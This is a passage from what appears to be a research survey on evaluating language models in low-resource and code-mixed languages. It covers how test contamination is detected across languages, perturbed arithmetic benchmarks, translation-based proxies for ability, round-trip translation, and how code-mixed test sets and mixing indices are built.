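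Neither method is designed to detect a leak from another language. A model that saw only the English desk question might answer the Hindi version correctly, but that exposure gives it no reason to favor the original Hindi wording over a paraphrase. Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model chooses the same option in English, Arabic and French. After training on half of the Arabic test questions, Qwen3 1.7B did so 80% of the time, up from 9%. But a model that can answer the questions without having seen them will also choose the same option in all three languages, so consistency alone doesn't prove contamination.

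### When the detector is weak in the language

Recognition on the quiz was higher in English than in other languages. It averaged 45.7% for the English part of AfriMGSM and 15.3% for its other languages. For MGSM, the figures were 44.0% and 29.6%. The quiz differs in quality between languages, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the other versions had leaked less.

The audit depends on GPT-4.1 to write plausible copies of the test questions. By its measure, the copies differ from the originals by 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU but by only 5.8% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM. In the eight combinations of benchmark and language where the difference is below 10%, the copies are so similar to the originals that a model could score near chance even if it had trained on the test. A test in a low-resource language can therefore appear uncontaminated because the detector works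 badly in that language. The detector can also wrongly suggest contamination, since misspelt synonyms make the copies easy to reject even for a model that has never seen the test.

STAMP has a similar weakness. If the paraphrases in a language are clumsy, a model may assign the original a higher probability even if it was never trained on it. The watermark also depends on how a tokenizer splits words into pieces, which can be less stable in languages with little data.

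The quiz prompt also names the dataset, and the name can change the result. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave the models the same 100 English problems twice, once labelled AfriMGSM and once labelled MGSM. Recognition differed by 1 percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and 23 for Gemma 3 12B, with an average of 9.7 across the models. Most of the gaps between datasets in the table are no larger than that average.

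Uppadhyay and colleagues accept these limits and call for validating the detectors in each language separately. One way would be to deliberately contaminate a model in Amharic, as Yao and colleagues did in other languages, and measure how often the detector flags the contamination.

### Changing the numbers in old questions

Another approach is to change the questions so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. If the school orders 370 desks instead of 250, the answer 150,000 is wrong. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) does this with 225 MGSM problems in nine languages, using five versions of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the templates, and native speakers checked them.

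The table shows accuracy averaged across five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, GPT OSS 120B and Gemma 3 27B. The last column leaves out Gemma and Gemini, whose accuracy fell the most.

| Language | Original | New numbers | Drop in points | Drop without Gemma and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.4% | 88.1% | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Chinese | 91.3% | 84.7% | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| French | 91.7% | 82.8% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
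| Japanese | 88.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Swahili | 90.3% | 81.3% | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Amharic | 74.6% | 66.4% | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Igbo | 76.0% | 65.1% | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| Yoruba | 70.6% | 59.8% | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Twi | 46.9% | 39.3% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Xu and colleagues report that scores fall more in low-resource languages. Measured in percentage points, this is true of only some of these languages, and the pattern is clear only when Gemma and Gemini are excluded. Across all five models, the Twi score falls by fewer points than the English score, but it starts much lower, so it loses 16% of its original value while the English score loses 10%.

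The drops show that the models are fragile, but not that they had memorised the answers. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a model that never saw the original problem may still get a longer multiplication wrong. Changing only the names made little difference, which fits both explanations, because replacing Adrien with Kofi changes neither the arithmetic nor the correct answer. The differences between languages don't clearly support memorisation either. English versions of these problems have been public the longest, yet when Gemma and Gemini are excluded, the drop in Yoruba is twice as large as in English. A more direct check would be to count how often a model answers a changed question with the original answer.

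Faulty questions also complicate the comparison. The original French questions include MGSM's mistranslations, which the new templates may have removed, so the true drop in French could be larger than 9 points. When Xu and colleagues changed the names and added an irrelevant sentence, all five models lost between 6.0 and 7.3 points in Japanese but no more than 2.0 in Chinese. Because the Japanese loss was so similar across models, it looks more like the result of errors in the new Japanese questions than of memorisation.

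Changing the questions can also change which model ranks first. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first of 12 models on the original questions, with an average of 86.2%. When the questions had new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, it fell to fourth with 71.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first with 74.8%. The order was the same with ten versions of each question as with five. The study did not cover newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.

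Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used a similar method with six open-weight models. They translated 100 mathematics templates into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. They report that scores on the new problems were lower than on MGSM, by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish. These drops are hard to reconcile with the study's English score ranges, which were 44% to 86% on MGSM and 49% to 87% on the new test. The models solved only 4 to 14% of the new problems in Yoruba, which shows a serious weakness. But MGSM has no Hindi, Arabic or Yoruba version, so the results in those languages cannot be used to test for memorisation.

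Ojewale and colleagues also translated IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its reply. Scores ranged from 56% to 88% in English, 36% to 62% in French, 20% to 50% in Arabic and 12% to 23% in Yoruba. They report that scores were 15 to 24% higher on Belebele, but only 0.5 to 3% higher on a translated MMLU. Neither difference can show how much memorisation contributes to the scores, because reading a passage, recalling a fact and following a format are different tasks.

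For someone choosing a model to tutor arithmetic in Hindi, its average score when each question is asked with several sets of numbers is more useful than its score on the published questions. Pupils will bring their own numbers, and a model that solves the problem for 250 desks but not for 370 will fail them whether it memorised the first answer or multiplies unreliably.

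## Can ability be estimated in a language without a good benchmark?

Hindi has several tests, but most languages have no good one. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 of roughly 7,000 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that weren't produced by machine translation. For the rest, researchers estimate ability indirectly by machine-translating existing tests, predicting a model's scores from how well it translates, or having it translate a text into the language and back.

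### Existing tests in 198 languages

Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, machine-translated tests of four tasks into 198 languages. They ran three multilingual models, XLM-R, Bloomz and Aya, on the translated tests to see whether the few languages in ordinary multilingual tests represent the others. The original selection was representative of high- and medium-resource languages, but it overstated the models' performance across low-resource languages. Scores also varied so much between low-resource languages that their average is a poor guide to performance in any one of them.

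The overestimate comes from how languages get tests. Suppose a region has ten low-resource languages, and three of them have a benchmark. A model solves 65% of the items in those three languages and would solve 45% in the other seven. The published average is 65%, but the true average is 51%. If *w* is the share of languages with a test, *T* the average score in those languages and *U* the average in the others, the overestimate is

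*(1 − w)(T − U)*

which here is 0.7 × 20, or 14 points. It would be zero if test-makers chose languages without regard to anything that affects scores. In practice they tend to choose languages with translators, websites and university departments, and these also supply models with training text.

Machine-translated tests can cover the other seven languages, but probably not equally well. Translation systems can translate from many more languages than they can reliably translate into, and a test has to be translated into the language being tested. Choenni and colleagues used machine-translated questions for both sides of their comparison, which removes any difference between human and machine translators. But the languages missing from the original tests probably also got the worst translations, so translation errors may explain part of the overestimate. In the 20 European languages of EU20,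 such errors explained up to about a third of the gap with English, and for Giriama the translation software was useless. Better methods exist, but the one in *Recovered in Translation* covers eight Eastern and Southern European languages, including Greek and Ukrainian, for which translation software already works reasonably well.

A high score on a machine-translated test is more informative than a low one. To answer most questions correctly, a model needs a readable translation and some ability in the language, unless it has memorised the English version. A low score may mean only that the translation was unreadable.

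### Predicting other scores from translation

Issaka and colleagues asked whether translation skill could stand in for the missing tests. They had 14 open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, translate English texts from three collections that have human translations. They scored the output with seven automatic measures. Some, like BLEU, count the words or characters the output shares with the human translation. Others, such as xCOMET, MetricX and SSA-COMET, are models trained to predict human ratings. They compared these scores with results on nine benchmarks using Pearson's correlation *r*, which is 1 when one score rises in a straight line with the other and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

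For Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the median correlation was .91 with xCOMET, .89 with MetricX, .87 with SSA-COMET and .79 with BLEU. Some of the correlations behind these medians cover only three languages, and three unrelated points will correlate above .95 by chance about one time in ten. Leaving those correlations out barely changes the result, with the xCOMET median falling from .91 to .90.

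Each correlation is calculated across languages within a single model. It shows, for example, that Phi-4 does better on a test in the languages it translates into well. It doesn't show whether the model that translates best into Hausa also reasons best in Hausa, which is what someone choosing a model for Hausa speakers needs to know. Comparing the 14 models within each language could test this, but the comparison would have to account for model size, because large models tend to do better at both translation and reasoning.

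The amount of training data could explain much of the correlation. A model that has read a lot of French will translate into French well and also do well on French tests, even if neither skill depends on the other. As a partial check, Issaka and colleagues grouped the languages by how much data they have. The table shows Phi-4's median correlations across all seven measures:

| Test (number of languages) | All | Much data | Moderate data | Little data |
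|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, reading (115) | .83 | .35 | .88 | .86 |
| HellaSwag, continuations (30) | .87 | .78 | .91 | .86 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions (31) | .76 | .44 | .88 | .46 |
| INCLUDE, regional exams (44) | .62 | .42 | .65 | .92 |
| AfriMMLU, knowledge (17) | .92 | – | .82 | −.08 |
| AfriXNLI, inference (17) | .72 | – | .44 | −.15 |

Belebele provides the best evidence that translation skill helps predict ability even when a language's data class is known, because the two scores correlate among low-resource languages and the test covers many of them. Its passages come from FLORES, one of the translation collections, but the correlation with xCOMET only drops from .93 to .91 when the models translate news texts from another collection. But the classes are broad. Gujarati and Bambara are both in class 1, yet Phi-4 scores 63% on Belebele in Gujarati and 32% in Bambara, probably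 because it was trained on far more Gujarati. A regression like the one in *Gold vs. Translation* could show whether translation scores still improve the prediction after controlling for how much text each language has.

AfriMMLU has the highest overall correlation in the table, but the correlation falls to −.08 among the languages with the least data. The test covers 16 African languages and French, and a single language far above the rest, as French is here, can produce most of a high correlation. In the African languages with the least data, Phi-4 also scores close to chance, so the test measures little that translation skill could predict. The −.08 therefore doesn't prove that the method fails in such languages, but it gives no reason to trust it there either.

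Even a strong correlation leaves room for large errors in a single language. If *s* is the standard deviation of the test scores, the typical error of a prediction is

*s·√(1 − r²)*

Phi-4's Belebele scores have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With *r* = .93, predicting them from translation skill gives a typical error of about 7 points, and errors of 14 points would not be rare. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, ranking languages by translation skill would also put about one pair in eight in the wrong order. For INCLUDE, where the correlation is .62, nearly three pairs in ten would be in the wrong order. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge, which a model can lack while translating well.

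Phi-4 is also a favourable example, which Issaka and colleagues chose because its results were stable. Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of −.74 between SSA-COMET and MGSM, so it tended to do worse at arithmetic in the languages it translated into better. This may be due more to the arithmetic test than to Gemma. The models had to answer without showing any reasoning, and Phi-4 solved only 36% of the problems in French and 2% in Bengali. A program that could not read Bengali digits had earlier marked half of the same Gemma model's correct Bengali answers wrong, and a similar fault could have distorted the result here.

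### Into the language and back

Round-trip translation needs no human translation for comparison. A model translates an English text into another language and then back into English, and a judge compares the two English versions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) used 200 texts, including academic abstracts, polite requests and slang. There were eight chains, each of which took a text through four languages before returning it to English. The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

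The judge was a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which listed the errors in each returned text. Translators use a similar scale to grade professional work. With *m* minor, *M* major and *C* critical errors, the score is

*Q = 100 − m − 5M − 25C*

A minor error is an awkward phrase, a major error changes the meaning, and a critical error loses the meaning completely or adds an invented statement. The usual pass mark is 80. A text with four major errors just passes, but one with a single critical error fails. Scores can fall below zero.

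| Model | Mean, well-resourced chains | Mean, African chain | Passed, African chain | Mean, South American chain | Passed, South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 84.4 | 78.5% | 66.4 | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 88.9 | 58.5 | 41.0% | 28.9 | 15.0% |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 88.5 | 49.1 | 30.5% | 3.9 | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (instruct) | 87.6 | 74.8 | 60.0% | 3.5 | 4.0% |
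| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 82.8 | 29.6 | 8.5% | 0.4 | 6.0% |

The best open-weight models average above 88 on the three well-resourced chains, but none averages more than 44 across the two low-resource chains. Results on those two differ widely, as Gemma 4 comes close to the pass mark on the African chain but loses almost everything on the South American one, which runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

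We can't tell from these scores whether Quechua or Guarani caused the collapse. A chain through four languages involves five translations. If each keeps 95% of the details, 77% survive, the same as if four translations were perfect and one lost 23%. Skorobogat and colleagues built the chains as a stress test and acknowledge that the chains obscure performance in individual languages. To measure ability in Guarani, translating from English to Guarani and back would be more useful.

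Even then, some errors would not show up in the English. Suppose the original text says that the 250 desks "cost an arm and a leg". A word-for-word Hindi translation would be about limbs and may baffle a Hindi reader, but translating it back word for word restores the original. A model can also use the same wrong word in both directions, so that the errors cancel, or leave English words untranslated. Hindi has several words for "you" that differ in politeness, and a rude choice becomes an ordinary "you" in English. A model can also write good Hindi but mistranslate it back into English, which introduces an error that the Hindi did not contain.

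Skorobogat and colleagues tried to test this weakness with 60 sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone. The models ranked almost as they had on the main test, with a rank correlation of .95. But errors can go undetected in both sets of sentences, so similar rankings don't show that the intermediate texts were good. The researchers also noticed that strong models tend to preserve awkward phrasing when translating back, and took this to mean that errors stay visible. But if an English idiom had been translated literally, preserving the phrasing would restore the original idiom and hide the error. A more direct check would be to have Hausa and Amharic speakers read a sample of the intermediate texts.

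The other evidence for the method is that round-trip scores agree with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was .94, compared with −.26 for INCLUDE and −.09 for a translated mathematics competition. These figures come from only six model versions, so .94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models. The result suggests that round trips measure writing better than exam questions do, which matters because many users ask chatbots to write. The seven languages tested, among them Chinese, French and German, all have plenty of data, so the result does not show whether Guarani speakers would agree with the scores.

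### What African tests add

IrokoBench, one of the few suites built for low-resource languages, adapts three English tests to 16 African languages. Its parts include AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI. Issaka and colleagues found that Phi-4 answers 30% to 36% of AfriMMLU questions correctly in Amharic, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo and Oromo, compared with 65% in French and about 25% for guessing. On AfriXNLI, where guessing gives 33%, the gap is much smaller, with scores of 34% to 40% in the same five languages and 45% in French. Phi-4 scores 85% in French on Belebele, so the prompt or the scoring may have lowered its AfriXNLI scores in every language.

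Phi-4 is a small model from 2024, so its near-chance scores are a poor guide to current models. On average, the five stronger models in *MGSM-Pro* solved most of the original arithmetic problems in Amharic and Igbo, but fewer than half in Twi. In the round-trip study, Gemini 3 Flash kept 78.5% of the texts acceptable through the African chain, while several other models kept almost none. The best of these models evidently handle some African languages far better than Phi-4 does, but models still differ much more in these languages than in well-resourced ones.

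### The tools are weakest where they matter most

All of these substitutes depend on a tool that needs data in the language. The quality of a translated test depends on the translation software, and predictions from translation skill depend on the programs that score translations. Issaka and colleagues warn that trained scoring programs may be biased in languages that they rarely saw in training. In their results for the 17 languages of AfriXNLI, Phi-4's correlation is .74 when the translations are scored by MetricX and .42 when they are scored by SSA-COMET, a program developed for African languages. The correlations don't show which program rates the translations more accurately.

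BLEU doesn't need training in the language, and its median of .79 suggests that the relationship isn't just an artefact of the trained programs. But BLEU needs human translations to compare with, and the largest of the three collections covers about 200 languages, so Issaka and colleagues' hope of rapidly assessing thousands of languages is hard to justify. A model that has memorised FLORES, as Bloomz apparently had, can also score well without being able to translate.

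Round trips avoid part of this problem because the judge reads only English, although the judge may still be unreliable. But the model under test interprets its own output, so errors can go undetected.

As with translated tests, researchers can validate these substitutes only where a good benchmark already exists. The relationship between translation and reading in 115 languages may not hold in a language with no Belebele version, just as the three tested languages in the example above were not representative of the other seven.

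### Which decisions a substitute can support

Substitutes are useful for deciding where to look more closely. A developer who can afford proper tests in ten more languages could use translation scores to choose languages where a model seems promising but its ability is uncertain. If a single-language round trip returns mostly nonsense, the developer has good reason not to offer the model for tasks that require both reading and writing that language. Getting the text back intact is weaker evidence that the model can do such tasks, because the version in between may still be bad. On a machine-translated test, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one, so the two methods work well together.

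None of the three can support a published claim that a model is nearly as good in Hausa as in English, or show which of two models with similar scores is better. They also can't show that a model gives sound medical advice or refuses dangerous requests in Hausa, since a model could translate well and still fail at both.

For such decisions, even a small human check would help a lot. If Hausa speakers judge whether 100 replies to realistic requests are acceptable, the percentage judged acceptable has a margin of error of at most about ten points. That is too imprecise to rank models of similar ability, but it is enough to distinguish a model that usually gives acceptable replies from one that usually doesn't.

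## How are code-mixed tests built, and do they resemble real writing?

Unlike a Hindi translation of an English question, code-mixed text has no standard form to aim for, and bilingual people mix their languages differently from one message to the next. Test-makers can collect text that people have already written or said, or produce mixed text themselves. Collected text is closer to real use but seldom comes with questions and answers.

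### Text that people wrote or said

Most collected text comes from social media. *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) combines 30 existing datasets, including Hindi-English tweets, Malayalam-English comments on film trailers, and forum posts by Chinese students at American universities. The spelling is the writers' own, and they switched languages for their own reasons. But *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) points out that tweets represent only one type of code-switching.

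Transcribed speech covers other situations. In *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024), a collection of Arabic and English conversations, 19.0% of utterances mix the two languages. The speakers also switched languages within a word 353 times, mostly by attaching the Arabic article *al-* to an English word. A dataset that assigns each word a single language has no good label for these words. Transcribed speech doesn't show how people type, because the transcriber chooses the script and spelling.

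A third source is text written to order. CodeMixBench includes 942 Hinglish (mixed Hindi-English) versions of English conversations, which a 2021 workshop prepared for a translation task. The language changes at 53% of word boundaries in these versions, compared with about 14% in the benchmark's Hindi-English social media posts. Unlike people posting online, people asked to write Hinglish have a reason to mix languages in every sentence.

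The first general benchmarks for code-mixed text date from 2020 and consist mainly of collected text. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020) combines 11 datasets in Hindi-English and Spanish-English. Its six tasks are identifying the language of each word, tagging parts of speech, finding names, judging sentiment, answering questions and natural language inference. *LinCE* (Aguilar and colleagues, 2020) has no question answering or inference, but it adds Nepali-English and a mixture of Modern Standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic.

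GLUECoS shows how scarce natural questions are. It has 12,601 Hindi-English sentences for sentiment but only 313 questions for question answering, 63 of them for testing. With so few test questions, a score has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way. Some of the questions were originally about pictures, so Khanuja and colleagues used a search program to find a Wikipedia passage for each. In one of the two grammar datasets, people had converted the romanised Hindi back to Devanagari by hand, which removes much of the difficulty of reading Hinglish as people type it.

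### Replacing words from a dictionary

The shortage persists. For *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), researchers could not obtain natural Hinglish questions with answers, so they took 2,242 Hindi items and used a dictionary to replace words with English ones, aiming for 40% of the content words in each text. They left function words such as pronouns, postpositions and conjunctions in Hindi because they considered switching them unnatural.

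The dictionary method could not produce the invented message *Kal meeting cancel ho gayi because client busy tha* ("Yesterday the meeting was cancelled because the client was busy"), since *because* is a conjunction. The method can also change a message's meaning. *Kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so a dictionary that lists only "tomorrow" would put the cancelled meeting in the future.

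### Two theories of where people switch

Other methods take their rules from linguistics. The idea of a matrix language comes from Carol Myers-Scotton's theory, in which that language supplies the word order and most of the function words and endings. Hindi is the matrix language of the message about the meeting. *Ho gayi* and *tha* mark the tense and come at the end of their clauses, as Hindi verbs do. The English words *meeting*, *cancel*, *client* and *busy* fit into the Hindi sentence structure.

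In 1980, Shana Poplack proposed the equivalence constraint, under which people switch languages only where both put the neighbouring parts in the same order. It allows the switch before *because*, since Hindi and English both place this conjunction between the two clauses. It rules out the switch between *busy* and *tha*, because English puts "was" before "busy". Yet Hinglish writers do switch at such points. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) reproduces a sentence containing *dieting par* ("on a diet"), where a Hindi postposition follows an English noun. A program that applied the constraint strictly would never generate this phrase.

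To generate text from these theories, a program matches the words in a sentence and its translation, analyses the grammar, and swaps parts where the theory permits. Yang and Chai note that the result depends heavily on the tools used for matching and analysis. Like translation software, these tools are likely to work worst in low-resource languages. Even with good tools, following a theory doesn't guarantee natural sentences, as *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (2023) warns in a study of Arabic-English.

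### Asking a language model to mix

Since 2023, prompting a language model has become the cheapest way to produce mixed text. Some prompts control the result more closely than others. For the question-answering benchmark CodeMixQA, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, 2026) turned ideas from both theories into instructions, and also tried prompts that asked for random or natural-sounding switches.

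*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), which concerns training text, uses a stricter prompt. The matrix language must stay dominant, 25–45% of the content words or phrases must come from the other language, and every non-trivial sentence must contain a switch. These rules are easy to check, but they make mixing much more regular than in conversation. The prompt also requires the embedded language to be in its native script, so Hindi words in an English sentence would appear in Devanagari, although many Hinglish writers use Latin letters.

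CodeMixBench is the largest recent example in terms of tasks and languages, with eight tasks and 18 languages. Besides the 30 collected datasets, it has 22 synthetic ones with about 22,400 items, which Yang and Chai made as follows:

1. They started with parallel texts. For MMLU they used an existing translation, and for GSM8K and TruthfulQA they had GPT-4 Turbo translate the English questions.
2. GPT-4 Turbo received each sentence in two languages and replaced parts of one version with the matching parts of the other.
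3. Programs removed sentences that had too little mixing or whose meaning seemed to have changed.
4. GPT-4 Turbo rated the remaining sentences from 1 to 3 for naturalness, coherence and readability. Any sentence with a 1 was dropped.

Yang and Chai justify this procedure with the equivalence constraint, but their prompt tells the model to "Randomly replace certain words or phrases" with their counterparts and never mentions grammar. Winata and colleagues therefore class the method as random word replacement. In one Chinese-English question about advertising, "media" appears in Chinese in three answer options and in English in the fourth. It's hard to see why a bilingual person would write the options that way.

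The evidence for the automatic ratings is also weak. Yang and Chai reviewed 20 MMLU items per language pair themselves and report 91.4% agreement with GPT-4 Turbo. They calculated agreement as 100% minus the average percentage difference between the ratings, so on the three-point scale, a 2 from the model and a 3 from the human still count as 67% agreement. At 91.4%, between a sixth and a quarter of the ratings could be wrong by a whole point.

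A more basic limitation is that all of CodeMixBench's questions on knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness are synthetic. It uses natural text only for labelling, sentiment and translation. A good Hindi-English mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the arithmetic in a real Hinglish message.

Sheokand and Sawant built a different benchmark, also called CodeMixBench, that tests whether models can write computer programs from code-mixed instructions. The shared name has apparently caused confusion, since Sheth and colleagues cite Yang and Chai as evidence on writing programs, which is not one of the eight tasks in Yang and Chai's benchmark.

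### How mixed is a sentence?

Researchers use several indices to describe how much a text mixes languages. Let *N* be the number of words in a sentence, *M* the number of words in its most common language, and *P* the number of switch points, where two neighbouring words are in different languages. The table gives three indices for the message about the meeting, first with *meeting* and *cancel* labelled as English and then with both labelled as Hindi loanwords.

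| Index | Formula | Labelled English | Labelled Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-mixing index, with switch points | (*N* − *M* + *P*)/*N* | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Code-mixing index, older version | 100(1 − *M*/*N*) | 44 | 33 |
| Switch-point fraction | *P*/(*N* − 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the first labelling, five of the message's nine words are English (*meeting*, *cancel*, *because*, *client*, *busy*) and the language changes four times. With the second, six are Hindi and the language changes twice, before and after *because client busy*. The older index is shown for the case where every word has a language label. Words without one, such as names and hashtags, are not counted in *N*.

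Neither labelling is clearly wrong. Many Hindi speakers use *meeting* in otherwise entirely Hindi sentences, and no fixed rule determines when a borrowed word becomes part of the language. Yet the choice halves the switch-point fraction. It also affects comparisons between languages. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of mixed speech from Africa, Nigerian Pidgin has the lowest index, 4.19, partly because its many words of English origin count as Pidgin.

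The older index ignores how often the languages alternate. Three Hindi words followed by three English ones score 50, and so do six words that alternate between the languages. In the *AfriSwitch* recordings, Akan has a slightly higher index than Swahili (28.20 against 25.72), even though Akan speakers switched far less often (2.89 times per utterance against 10.29) and for longer each time.

Adding the switch points addresses this but changes the scale. With two languages, the older index cannot exceed 50, while the newer one can exceed 1. Ten words that alternate between the languages score (10 − 5 + 9)/10, or 1.4, on the newer index. Srivastava and Singh describe another version, which takes a weighted average of the two components. Since researchers call all of these the code-mixing index, published values are often impossible to compare.

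In GLUECoS, Khanuja and colleagues describe their index as the share of words that are not in the matrix language, but they report values of up to 149.95, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Their definition also differs from the older formula because the matrix language need not be the one with the most words. In the first labelling of the message, Hindi is the matrix language but English has more words, so their definition gives 56% and the older index gives 44. *GupShup* (2021), a collection of Hinglish conversations, notes that ideally a human annotator would identify the matrix language of each sentence.

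None of these indices measures whether a sentence is natural or even makes sense. Srivastava and Singh took the sentence *Father ab hospital mein hi rahenge* ("Father will stay in the hospital now") and swapped *father* and *hospital*, so that it meant "The hospital will stay in the father now". Each of the five measures they examined gave both versions the same score.

### When the language labels are wrong

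An index is accurate only if its word labels are, and romanised text is hard to label. The Hindi words *me* ("in") and *to* ("then") look like English words, so a program needs context to identify them. Srivastava and Singh ran five language-identification programs on the same mixed text, and the labels differed so much that the same index gave significantly different scores.

Names cause errors too. Srivastava and Singh give the entirely English sentence *Tendulkar scored more centuries than Kohli in Delhi* as an example. If a program labels the three names as Hindi, only five of the eight words count as English, and the sentence has four switch points. The newer index is then 0.88, almost the same as for the message about the meeting.

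Such errors also affect what ends up in a dataset, because researchers use language identification to find mixed text among millions of posts. Among the Hinglish datasets that Srivastava and Singh examined, one for sarcasm includes a tweet in romanised Tamil, and one for inference includes a sentence entirely in English, "KASTURI is speaking to his son". A model that misreads the Tamil tweet loses marks for Hinglish, and a model that handles the English sentence correctly gains marks without having to read any mixed text.

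Human labels are more reliable, but people also disagree. Srivastava and Singh asked three bilingual people to rate how mixed sentences were, from 0 (no mixing) to 10. One sentence with no mixing according to the indices got ratings of 0, 1 and 9. Generated text is easier to label because the program that made it can record which words it replaced.

### What generated sentences leave out

The most visible difference is spelling. In the examples that Srivastava and Singh collected from Hinglish datasets, the Hindi word for "not" appears as *nahi*, *nai*, *nae*, *nhi* and *ni*. A model that doesn't recognise *ni* may read a complaint as praise. A test that always uses *nahi*, or that writes Hindi in Devanagari, would miss this weakness.

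Winata and colleagues note that people usually romanise Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu when mixing them with English, but keep the original script for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The CodeMixBench procedure has no step that romanises Hindi, so its synthetic Hindi-English questions presumably mix Devanagari with Latin letters. Some people do write this way, but scores on these questions may not hold for romanised text.

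*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) addresses this with romanised instructions that mix English with Indian languages. Bilingual annotators rated samples for naturalness with moderate agreement (an average kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They generally agreed less on more heavily mixed text. Kappa was 0.249 in the Arabic-English study, although the two studies used different rating scales and versions of kappa. An average rating is a weak basis for approving a dataset if bilingual speakers can't agree on which sentences are natural.

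Synthetic tests also mostly take their topics from English exams, whereas people mix languages when they complain about politicians or arrange to see a film. And a generated sentence has no human writer, whose age, home town and relationship with the reader would affect how they mix languages.

Yang and Chai list several reasons people switch languages, including a missing word, a term that is hard to translate, the person addressed, and emotion. Random replacement switches words without any such reason. It might turn the message about the meeting into *Yesterday baithak radd ho gayi kyonki grahak busy tha*, which is grammatically acceptable but sounds like something nobody would say. The sentence uses formal Hindi words for "meeting", "cancelled" and "client", which office workers often say in English, but changes *kal* to "yesterday", which they have little reason to do.

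Templates can introduce mistakes. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) describes a test with 2,619 sentences per language, built by inserting names and facts into fixed patterns. Ten graduate students checked the patterns, but not every sentence made from them. A pattern such as *X kahan paida hua tha?* ("Where was X born?") is correct for a man, but for a woman it should end in *hui thi*. Someone who checked the pattern with only a man's name would miss the error.

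### Comparing natural and generated text

The most direct comparisons concern training, and their results conflict. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) reports that Santy and colleagues found natural mixed text improved models more than synthetic text did. *From Machine Translation to Code-Switching* (2021) reports almost no difference on two GLUECoS tasks. A model scored 59.7 on inference and 58.8 on sentiment after further training on real text, compared with 59.6 and 59.4 after training on generated text. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

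Generated text might make a poor test even if it were as good as real text for training. A model can learn which Hindi and English words go together from an odd sentence, but a test has to represent what users write.

Human judgements are closer to what a test needs. Sheth and colleagues mention evaluations in which people found only 60–65% of generated sentences acceptable. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate natural sentences, which also contain typing errors and odd phrasing. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* (2024) describes a better design, in which bilingual speakers received natural and generated comments in random order, rated how natural the language switching was, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one.

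Mazumder and Anil cite a study in which larger language models favoured natural switches between languages over synthetic ones in pairs of nearly identical sentences. They also report that popular mixing indices correlate poorly with human judgements of acceptability. Removing sentences with a low index, as Yang and Chai did, therefore ensures that the remaining text is mixed, but not that people would find it acceptable.

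Synthetic text in CodeMixBench has a much higher switch-point fraction than real writing, but the two were not selected in the same way. Yang and Chai removed synthetic sentences that scored below 0.1, while the collected posts may include many in a single language. In Spanish-English, the fraction is 0.31 for the synthetic MMLU questions and 0.077 for tweets, and in Hindi-English it is 0.25 and 0.137. The Spanish-English tweets contain nearly as many Spanish words as English ones, so their low fraction probably means that many individual tweets hardly mix the languages at all. Applying the same filter to both kinds of text would show how much of the difference remains.

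Comparing test scores would be even more informative. Bilingual speakers could write arithmetic questions as they would type them to a friend, with their own spelling and language switches. Researchers could translate these questions into English and Hindi, generate mixed versions from the translations, and give the original and generated sets to the same models. If the models' scores and rankings were similar on both sets, generated questions would be a reasonable substitute for human-written ones in that language pair and subject.

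Generated tests, like translated ones, have the advantage that every mixed question has an English original with the same answer. They can therefore measure the effect of a particular kind of mixing, even if few people mix languages that way.

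## How much do models lose on code-mixed input, and why?

A code-mixed question generated from an English one has the same answer, so researchers can give a model both versions and compare the scores. Winata and colleagues did this for factual knowledge by building CodeMixQA. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that models still often got wrong, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mix each one with 12 other languages, one at a time. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Latin letters, which makes 16 variants.

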